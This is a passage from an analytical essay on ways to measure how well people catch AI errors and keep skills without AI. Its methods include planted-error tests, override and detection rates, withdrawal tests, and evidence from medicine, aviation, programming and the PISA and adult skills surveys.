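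An office that reviews AI recommendations could do much the same. It would take past cases whose right answer is known, prepare a wrong AI recommendation for some and a correct one for the others, and mix these cases into the ordinary queue. The detection rate would be the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate would be the share of correct ones they reject. The office would have to intercept every planted case before it affected anyone, which is simple for an old benefits claim but much harder for a patient waiting for treatment.

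*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experimental study of AI-assisted decisions, also measures over-reliance (one minus the detection rate) and under-reliance (the false rejection rate) separately. Both measures matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

With both rates in hand, the override rate becomes informative after all, because the office can use it to estimate how often the AI is wrong:

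AI error rate = (override rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false rejection rate)

This gives (4.34 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 3%, for Office A and (4.3 − 2) ÷ (25 − 2), or 10%, for Office B. The estimate assumes that reviewers catch planted errors as often as they catch real ones.

That assumption is the method's weak point. Testers are likely to invent the kind of errors that people think of, whereas Mitchell and colleagues stress that AI systems make errors in patterns that people don't detect by reviewing the output. The safest source of planted errors is therefore the AI's own past mistakes, though testers can use only the ones that somebody found. How often testers plant errors also matters, because people in laboratory search tasks miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An office that planted an error in every fifth case would therefore make its reviewers more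 alert than they are on a normal day.

If an office plants errors rarely, results accumulate slowly. A reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a month, with one planted error per 100 cases, produces ten results a month. Measuring a detection rate of 80% to within eight percentage points takes about 100 results, which is ten months of work for one reviewer, so the method suits teams better than individuals.

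Another method is to count real failures. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database according to whether people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, but wider use could produce more incidents even if people checked as carefully as before. The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

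### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test with planted errors, conducted in a psychology laboratory. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a task but keep thinking about the problem, as they do when they use a calculator.

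The participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic example, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered on their own and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers (the detection rate) and 7.3% of its correct ones (the false rejection rate).

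The low detection rate overstates the harm. People without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. A fairer measure is the difference in accuracy between people without the chatbot and everyone who had access to it, including those who ignored it. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. They also rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

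In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Of 450 online participants, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They had a higher detection rate than the rest (42.3% compared with 20.0%) and a lower false rejection rate (7.8% compared with 12.4%). They were therefore better at telling good answers from bad, not just more suspicious, and an override rate alone could not have shown the difference. But they still got only 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

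The word "surrender" somewhat overstates these results. The experiments recorded whether people adopted an answer, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Participants also had reason to trust the chatbot, since most people know that such systems are usually right on short puzzles, and those in the first experiment never learned that this one was often wrong. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

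Some evidence from medicine suggests that professionals don't always do better, even on their own subject. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the computer's help. Six readers is a very small sample, and this too was a test rather than ordinary practice, but the result is a reason to test experts instead of assuming that they will catch what others miss.

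### Decisions without a right answer

Planted errors can measure deference only where an answer can be wrong. Many of the most important decisions, such as which evidence to trust or what to recommend to a minister, have several defensible answers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference in such cases. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For each of four analytical choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

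The specialists agreed with the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the roughly half expected if they had ignored it. The coin tosses behind those choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

None of the specialists was wrong to agree, and some were probably persuaded by a good argument. But if thousands of specialists used the same agent, most would lean the same way, and readers of their reports might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

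They would also have little chance of finding out why. More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents as much as it swayed students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. An organisation that wants to know how far its experts defer to AI should therefore not rely on asking them. It could vary the AI's advice at random, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did, or have experts record a view before they see the advice and count how often they change it.

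### Noticing an error and acting on it

A critic might object that planted errors test the wrong thing, since reviewers sometimes see that a recommendation is wrong and approve it anyway because of how their workplace is run. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that short deadlines, productivity targets and pressure from above make it reasonable for officials in public agencies to go along with the system. Questioning a recommendation takes time and may annoy a manager, while approving it rarely gets anyone into trouble.

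From 2014, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons they did not do so more often included lack of time and fear of their supervisors' reaction. Such a low rate would be fine if the algorithm had almost always been right, but these reasons suggest that clerks could not always overrule it when it was wrong.

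The objection is sound, and it shows that the detection rate itself has two parts:

detection rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors acted on

A detection rate of 25% could mean that reviewers notice only a quarter of the errors and reject every one they notice, or that they notice 80% and reject fewer than a third of those. The office needs better-trained reviewers or a different way of presenting the cases if reviewers miss most errors, but training would be wasted if they already notice the errors and aren't free to reject them.

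A planted-error test can miss reviewers who notice errors but approve them anyway. If reviewers suspect that a case is a test, rejecting it carries no risk for them and may earn them praise, so they may reject far more errors in tests than in real cases. To distinguish failing to notice an error from failing to act on it, an office could confidentially ask reviewers whether they had doubts about a random sample of cases they had just approved, including some planted ones. It could also compare how much work it takes to approve and to reject a case. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written justification, a low override rate is partly due to the extra work. The office could also record how often managers reverse reviewers' overrides.

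In Spatola's research, people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time, and once they did, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A test in the first week after an AI system is introduced would therefore probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Repeating the test with the same reviewers every few months would show whether their vigilance was fading.

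### Time to review

The simplest measure of whether people can still decide is how much time they have for each case. A reviewer who must clear 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. An office can time experienced staff working without a quota to learn how long a proper check takes. If it takes them ten minutes, the reviewer can properly check at most one case in five, even if the procedure manual requires a check of every case.

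Unlike the other measures, time per case changes early. When an agency gives the same staff twice as many AI recommendations to approve, the time available for each halves at once, perhaps long before a serious error gets through. The measure also needs only staffing figures and a count of decisions, not test cases or access to the AI system.

Recorded review time is more useful for ruling out careful review than for confirming it. The software may record ten minutes for a file that lay open while the reviewer did something else, and a specialist may need only 20 seconds to see that a scan is normal. More time also does not guarantee more scrutiny. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 participants, some had 30 seconds for each question and others had as long as they wanted. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, so extra time helped people who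 were thinking for themselves. But among those who consulted the chatbot, people with unlimited time adopted 74.6% of its wrong answers, about the same as the 72.3% adopted by those with the limit. An agency that gave its reviewers more time might see little improvement unless they also had a reason to use it, such as finding out afterwards which of their approvals were mistakes.

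## Testing what people can do without the tool

Taking the AI away and measuring what people can do directly tests whether they could do the work themselves if the system failed or their institution stopped using it. Planted errors cannot show this, because they test how well people check an AI while they are using it.

### The withdrawal test

A full withdrawal test takes three measurements of the same people on comparable tasks. U0 is their unaided performance before they adopt the AI. A1 is their assisted performance after they have used it for some time, and U1 is their unaided performance at that later date. These give two differences:

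gain G = A1 − U0

loss L = U0 − U1

Suppose a group of inspectors judges 80% of cases correctly before adopting an AI tool. A year later, they judge 90% correctly with the tool and 74% without it. Their accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than before when they use the tool and 6 points lower when they don't.

Performance can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a run of harder cases. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that never had the tool and takes the same tests on the same dates. If that group slipped from 80% to 78%, the inspectors would probably have slipped to 78% even without the AI. Their loss from using the AI would then be only 4 points, and their gain would be 12.

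Whether adoption pays depends on how often the AI is available. If p is the share of cases in which it is, average performance after adoption is:

p × A1 + (1 − p) × U1 = U0 + pG − (1 − p)L

Adoption pays when this is higher than U0, which means that pG must be larger than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

For G = 10 and L = 6, the break-even point is 6 ÷ 16, or 0.375. At that level, the inspectors' average gain from cases with the AI equals their average loss from cases without it, at 3.75 points each.

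This standard is easy to meet. Software that works 99% of the time would meet it unless the loss was at least 99 times the gain, so outages alone are rarely a good reason to refuse a useful tool. But the average can understate the harm if the cases without the tool are the most serious ones, or if every hospital loses the same system on the same day.

### The skill of noticing errors

The formula leaves out a more important skill, noticing when the tool is wrong. It treats A1 as fixed, but assisted performance depends partly on what people can still do themselves. Suppose the inspectors' AI is right in 80% of cases. If the inspectors catch half of its errors and reject none of its correct answers, they get 90% of cases right. If they lose practice and catch only a quarter of the errors, they get 85% right. The gain halves to 5 points, and the break-even point rises from 0.375 to about 0.55.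 A single test soon after adoption would miss this decline, because people would still have most of their old skill.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. On 18 consulting tasks within the AI's abilities, people who had the AI worked faster and produced better answers. On one task that the researchers chose because it was beyond those abilities, people with the AI were about a fifth less likely to reach the correct solution than people without it. The experiment did not follow people long enough to detect a loss of skill, but it suggests that a withdrawal test should check whether people catch planted errors in the AI's answers, as well as how they perform without the AI.

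### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The Polish colonoscopy study comes close to a full withdrawal test, because Budzyń and colleagues report all three measurements. Pedersen and colleagues also report all three for Norway, though they measured unaided performance after removing the software altogether. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma (Poland) or a polyp of at least 5 mm (Norway), without adjusting for differences between patients.

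| | U0 | A1 | U1 | Gain G | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 7.6 | −4.4 |

The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they had found without it before adoption. Taken at face value, the gain is negative, and adoption would lower detection however often the software was available. Yet a comparison of only the later examinations would suggest that the software helped by 2.9 points. That comparison measures A1 − U1, which equals G + L, so it counts any loss of unaided skill as a benefit of the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the randomised trials behind the software's good reputation made the same mistake, because their control groups may have included doctors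 who were already used to it.

The negative gain is also a reason to doubt the data. Software that raised detection in many trials probably didn't lower it here, so something else may have lowered detection in all the later examinations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If busier doctors or different patients had lowered detection by four points throughout the second period, the true loss would be 2 points and the gain would be slightly positive. A comparison group of clinics that never installed the software could have shown whether this happened, but the study had none.

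Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the estimated effect hardly changed. They had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for that. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and a few doctors account for much of the loss. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, a change small enough to be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. So even if the loss is real, the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

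The Norwegian results have a different weakness. The less experienced doctors had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and they kept learning while it ran. Their unaided rate rose by 4.4 points, but the increase nearly disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Three doctors with below-average rates had performed few examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's figure. If the group would normally have improved over those months, an unchanged rate could conceal a loss of skill. The trial also included only 678 examinations by this group before and 476 after, so it would probably have missed a real change of five points.

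Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why they found no clear loss among experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A withdrawal test measures performance, which depends on effort as well as skill. A doctor who usually has the software may look less carefully on days without it, and her performance could recover as soon as she knows it has been permanently removed. Budzyń and colleagues say the likely mechanism is reduced motivation, focus and responsibility. Testers could distinguish reduced effort from lost skill by repeating the unaided test over several weeks, since effort could return within days, whereas a lost skill should take practice to rebuild.

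A Japanese study makes it less likely that timing is the whole explanation. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with detection software and some without. In the examinations without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change, even though both groups had the software for other patients throughout, as the Polish doctors did. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss, and the study was not randomised.

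*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. Even with the Norwegian and Japanese studies, the evidence is limited and conflicting. The Polish result justifies a larger test with a proper comparison group, but it isn't reliable enough to estimate how much skill doctors lose.

### When learners have the tool from the start

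In never-skilling, people never learned the skill, so they have no earlier unaided score (U0) to compare against. The best test is to randomly assign similar learners to work with or without the AI, and later test both groups unaided. The loss is the difference between the two groups' scores.

In an experiment that Tsipursky describes, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised as usual, another practised with a chatbot that would supply answers, and a third used a guided tutor that encouraged students to work through each problem. All of them then took an exam without AI.

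| Compared with ordinary practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

The guided tutor avoided the loss, which suggests that the harm came from how students used the AI rather than from its presence. But students who used the tutor did not learn measurably more than those who used neither tool, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have overestimated both. The experiment covered particular topics and an early generation of AI models, so the 17% does not show how much today's students lose.

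*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Anthropic found a similar pattern among programmers. Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task with a library new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also told to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, which people also need to do when they check an AI's work.

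The quiz came right after a single short task, so the trial shows that people learned less in one sitting, but not that they would still know less after months with the same library, when they might have had to fix many of the assistant's mistakes. A quiz also measures understanding, which isn't quite the same as being able to write the program unaided.

Workplace evidence suggests that novices can retain what they learn with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with larger gains among newer and less skilled staff. The researchers used the assistant's outages as a natural withdrawal test and found that agents who had worked with it kept some of their improvement. In the terms above, L was negative because they had become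 better at working without the tool. The doctors whom Orzeszko and colleagues studied also did well after training with AI, though there were only six.

An unplanned outage is a useful test because nobody can prepare for it. But the outages weren't assigned at random, and an agent who remembers the previous day's suggestions during a short outage may not remember them after a year. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that agents learned, but weaker evidence that the skill lasts.

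Tsipursky tentatively attributes the difference to feedback. A support agent edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and applies what she learned to the next conversation. A student who copies a complete solution skips the work the exercise was meant to require. This explanation is plausible and fits the guided tutor result, where students who had to work through the problems avoided the loss. But it remains untested, because nobody has yet varied the feedback while keeping the task and the tool the same.

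### Skills that fade at different rates

One overall score can hide which part of a job people have forgotten. Airline pilots are a useful case because they have used extensive automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

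The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

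Bainbridge had expected operators' manual skills to deteriorate too, so this result supports only part of her argument. A test of hand-flying alone would have been falsely reassuring. However, Casner and colleagues had no U0, because they had not tested the same pilots before the pilots began to rely on automation, and some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The link with mind-wandering is only a correlation, and pilots with weaker skills may find it harder to stay engaged.

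Routine office skills can fade as well. Lenharo reports on a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had planned to test them, which suggests that an organisation may discover this kind of loss only when it changes its software.

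The pilots and the programmers had the most difficulty with similar tasks, namely understanding a situation and diagnosing what had gone wrong. Two small studies can't establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to score diagnosis separately, because a profession could keep most of its routine skills and still be unable to supervise the AI.

### Confidence and performance

Surveys asking people about their own skills are much cheaper than withdrawal tests. In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. News coverage could spread this worry even if nobody's skills had changed. People can also lose skills without worrying. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the students who had practised with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

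In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) compared confidence with performance in three surveys over about six months. The participants were students and staff at a German university, with 21 in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. In each survey they tried to solve four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. The hardest problem was to maximise a profit within given constraints.

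In the third survey, 93.8% of those who answered the confidence question thought their solution to the hardest problem was correct, up from 63.6% in the first. The share of correct solutions changed little, from 50.0% to 47.8%, so measuring confidence alone would have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

The confidence and accuracy percentages describe different groups, because the researchers asked people who had used ChatGPT about their confidence but calculated accuracy for everyone who submitted an answer. The paper gives two figures for accuracy on this problem in the third survey, 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another. The first matches its count of 11 correct answers out of 23. The group's membership changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group. Because participants could use ChatGPT, the study did not directly measure what they could do unaided.

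In the same study, the share of participants who believed that they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, even as confidence in the answer to the hardest problem rose. Whether people seemed to be gaining or losing confidence therefore depended on which question they were asked. Neither question measures skill. Self-reports are more useful as a supplement to an unaided test, with researchers asking people to predict their scores beforehand. If the predictions stay high while the scores fall, people probably won't seek out practice on their own.

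### The dependency ratio

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a measure that does not require anyone to work without the AI. Their dependency ratio compares how well the AI does alone with how well the person and the AI do together:

D = AI-alone performance ÷ joint performance

In Di Santi and Florida's example, an engineer working alone diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI alone diagnoses 80%, and the two together diagnose 92%. D is 0.80 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.87. They suggest reading values below 0.5 as human-dominated work, 0.5 to 0.8 as balanced, and 0.8 to 1 as dominated by AI. A value above 1 means the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone.

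The ratio shows whether human involvement improves the result. If D is 1, the organisation would do equally well by accepting everything the AI produced. But the formula does not include the engineers' unaided score of 70%. If engineers could diagnose only 30% of faults alone and the joint score stayed at 92%, D would still be 0.87. The ratio therefore does not show whether a profession could take over from the AI.

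Di Santi and Florida tested their measures on 1,000 simulated workers. Under one set of assumptions, the dependency ratio, D, was 1.00 for workers who always used the AI, 1.03 for those who used it half the time and 1.48 for those who never used it. The last group had the highest ratio because they performed worse than the AI, even though they did not depend on it at all. Di Santi and Florida say that values above 1 indicate poor integration rather than literal dependence, but that makes the name misleading in the cases where a warning would matter most.

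A simulation could not have validated the ratio in any case. Di Santi and Florida programmed the simulated workers to learn about 48 times faster from working alone than from working with the AI, and to lose skill through repeated reliance on it, so those who always used the AI ended up with little skill. They acknowledge that the results are not evidence about real people. To validate the ratio, researchers would have to calculate it for real workers, withdraw the AI, and check whether those with higher ratios lost more of their performance.

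Di Santi and Florida also define a drift rate, the change in unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. This equals −L divided by elapsed time, and measuring it requires periodic tests with the AI switched off. In the simulation, the rate was almost zero even for workers who always used the AI, probably because it was averaged over the final part of each run, when those workers had little skill left to lose. The same could happen in a real occupation that began testing ten years after adopting AI. Scores could be stable because most of the loss had already happened, and testers would not know this without a record of earlier performance.

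### Testing a whole occupation

Almost all the studies above tested volunteers or the staff of a few workplaces. To learn whether people in an occupation are losing their unaided skill, testers would need a random sample from a professional register or from employers' staff lists. They would have to pay participants and try hard to persuade reluctant people to take part, since those who fear they have lost the skill have the most reason to refuse. International surveys such as PISA already use representative samples, but they test general skills rather than occupational ones.

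Testing live work also takes many cases. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28.4% of examinations and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22.4%. They would need about 820 unaided examinations before adoption and 820 after. Adding a comparison group makes the estimate more trustworthy but also adds random variation, so each group would then need about 1,640 examinations in each period, or roughly 6,600 in all. The true number would be higher because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

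Standard test cases would reduce the burden. If scores on a test typically varied by 15 points from person to person, about 400 people in each round would be enough to detect an average fall of three points. Everyone would face cases of known difficulty, so a change in the mix of patients could not distort the result. No patient would have to go without a tool that might help them. However, standard cases are less realistic than practice. A recorded colonoscopy can test whether a doctor notices a growth, but not whether she would have steered the camera to it.

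The cases would have to change from one round to the next, because people remember them and discuss them with colleagues. But testers should keep some cases secret and reuse them, so that they can tell whether a new set is harder than the last. The test should also cover diagnosis and unusual situations, where the pilots and programmers did worst. Testers should report new entrants' results separately, since never-skilling would show up in those results first.

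The stakes of the test also affect scores. If people could lose their licence over a poor score, they would practise beforehand, and the test would overstate what they could do on an ordinary day. If nothing depended on the score, some would not try. One compromise is to keep individual results confidential and pay people for correct answers. Testers could also test a random part of the sample without notice and the rest after a few weeks of practice. The difference would show how quickly people recover their skills, which a government would need to know if it were relying on them to take over.

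A comparison group is the hardest thing to obtain. Once a tool is in general use, the few people who still avoid it are probably unusual in other ways. A health service could solve this by choosing at random which hospitals receive a new system first, and testing staff at every hospital before the rollout and again before the last hospitals adopt it. Once every hospital had the system, there would be no comparison group, but the service would know how much skill staff had initially lost and could measure later changes against the original baseline.

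Airlines could start most easily because their pilots already return to simulators for regular checks. Regulators could add a session without the map display and publish the average results. Most other occupations would have to create a new test. Those that have already adopted AI can no longer measure U0 and would have to reconstruct it from old exam results or performance records, if anyone kept them.

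## National and international skill surveys

Governments have a record of general skills, such as reading and arithmetic, from before chatbots. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has tested 15-year-olds since 2000 in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). It has also tested adults since 2011 in the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC).

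### How the surveys produce a score

Each country in PISA draws a random sample of schools and then a random sample of 15-year-olds within them. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. *PISA 2025* (2026), from the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment, reports that 5,619 pupils from 183 schools in England took the two-hour test on computers.

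In PISA, each student answers a randomly assigned subset of the questions. A statistical model estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is, which puts all students on the same scale. Because each student's estimate is rough, the OECD generates several plausible scores per student, as *A1 PISA analysis* explains, and calculates a country's average from each set of scores. The differences between those averages are part of the reported uncertainty.

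The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that member countries averaged 500 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, was 100. About two-thirds of students therefore score within 100 points of the average. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students around age 15 gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, though this varies a lot between countries.

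To compare one test with the next, the OECD repeats some questions, which it keeps secret in between. If students do worse on the repeated questions, scores fall. But those questions can also become harder for reasons unrelated to general skill, such as schools dropping a topic, and this shifts the whole scale slightly. This "link error" affects every country at once, so testing more students does not reduce it.

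The adult survey uses similar methods for people aged 16 to 65. Interviewers visit participants at home and give them tasks in literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. In the adaptive tasks, the problem may change while the participant is working on it.

Both surveys mostly record unaided performance, because a supervisor or interviewer is present and the test offers no chatbot, although people may use a calculator. The surveys can provide the withdrawal test's U0 and U1 for whole populations, but not A1, and they sample different people each time.

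### The PISA 2025 results

The OECD published the latest PISA results on 8 September 2026. The averages and three-year changes below come from the OECD's *Executive Summary*, and the ten-year changes from *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. The changes cover only countries with comparable results.

| | OECD average, 2025 | Change since 2022 | Change since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 461 | −14 | −28 |
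| Mathematics | 463 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | 482 | −3 (could be chance) | −7 |

All three averages were the lowest that PISA had recorded. Students' reading scores fell most on tasks with long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, scores also fell more on tasks that required students to evaluate a text or combine several sources than on tasks that required them to find a single fact, though the decline was more even over the whole period to 2025. People need these reading skills to check an AI's answer, so the decline is probably the most worrying result for decision-making capacity.

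PISA 2025 also included a new test of computational problem solving, in which students wrote simple programs and experimented with computer models. Almost two-thirds reached the benchmark level, according to the OECD (2026), but only half did so while also showing basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. There is no trend yet, and the full analysis is due in May 2027. Students could consult tutorials, examples and feedback as they worked, so this test is the closest PISA comes to measuring assisted performance. However, the help showed students how to proceed and did not do the task for them.

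The OECD also asked students how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. Its *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students across member countries used them at least weekly to help them learn. Students who never or almost never drafted written assignments with AI averaged 509 in science, while those who did so almost every day averaged 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

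The pattern was different for students who used AI more generally "to help me learn". In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, weekly users scored much like non-users after an adjustment for family background. Students who used AI almost every day scored lower, as did those who used it twice a month or less.

### Did AI cause the decline?

*Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) states that PISA found that AI "has led to a decline" in skills and test scores. PISA cannot show this, and the same article quotes the OECD's warning that the pattern may reflect who uses AI. Students who struggle with essays have more reason to let a chatbot write them, so daily users may have been weaker students to begin with. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in a classroom experiment by comparing groups that practised with and without a chatbot.

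The scores suggest that the students differed in ways other than AI use. If each use of AI lowered scores a little, students who used it twice a month would score between non-users and weekly users, but they scored below both. Family wealth is unlikely to explain why daily users did worse, because frequent users tend to come from better-off homes. Comparing countries doesn't settle whether AI use lowers scores, because Japan and Estonia score highly with relatively little AI use, while other high-scoring countries use it much more.

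Even if AI use caused the whole 28-point gap in science and an equal loss in reading, it would explain less than half of the 14-point fall in reading. About one student in five used AI almost daily, so a 28-point loss for each of them would have lowered the average by about 5.6 points.

The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) reported that reading scores peaked in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. In the OECD countries with comparable results, mathematics scores fell from 490 in 2018 to 475 in 2022, and nearly all students took the 2022 test before ChatGPT was released that November. Mathematics scores have not fallen any faster since.

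PISA reading scores fell by 14 points in the seven years to 2022 and by another 14 in the next three, so the yearly decline more than doubled. AI could have this effect, especially if students get chatbots to summarise what they should be reading. The fall was also much larger among advantaged students (20 points) than among disadvantaged ones (4 points), and advantaged students tend to use AI more often. This is the best evidence in PISA that AI has done some harm, but it is circumstantial, and several other things changed over the same years.

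One was schooling during and after the pandemic. The students tested in 2025 were about ten or eleven when the pandemic began. The length of school closures does not predict the results well, since Sweden kept its schools open and lost 21 points in reading, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change. But children also missed more school afterwards. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

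Phones and social media may also have contributed. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, suggested that skimming social media and reading less for pleasure may be making it harder for students to deal with complex texts, but added, "We cannot say for sure", according to Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026). More students than in 2022 spent over an hour a day on social networks, but students' total leisure time on devices fell, and countries where phone bans spread fastest did not have noticeably different trends in reading or science.

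Students may also have tried less hard. In most countries, they reported putting less effort into the test than in 2018 or 2022, and more of them gave fast, wrong answers. Fatigue does not seem to be the reason, since the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found that reading scores had often fallen even more among students who took the reading test first. Reduced effort would make PISA a worse measure of skill, but it might still matter for decision-making capacity, because students who won't work through a long text in a test may not read an AI's answer closely enough to check it.

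AI may have contributed to the recent fall in reading scores, but PISA cannot show how much. At least half of the decline since 2015 happened before students had chatbots.

### Adults before AI

The latest adult survey is a baseline from before mass AI use. Interviewers collected the data from September 2022 to August 2023, according to the OECD's *PIAAC 2nd Cycle Database*, so ChatGPT appeared about three months after they started. Few people relied on ChatGPT even when the interviews ended. Only 13% of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork in 2023, while 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork in a later survey, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*.

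Adults' literacy and numeracy had already declined or stagnated in most countries over the previous decade, with larger falls among people with little education, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating*. GESIS's *Presentations from the PIAAC Conference 2025* reports that about 26% of adults were at or below the lowest numbered level in literacy. If the next survey shows a further fall, some of it may be a continuation of this trend.

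That survey could be years away. The OECD's *The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* lists another round of data collection for 2024–2029, but it belongs to the current cycle, and the later rounds of the first cycle mostly added new countries. The first cycle began in 2011 and the second started collecting data in 2022, so at the same pace most countries would next test their adults in about 2033. PISA has moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle, according to K-12 Dive, which puts its next test in 2029.

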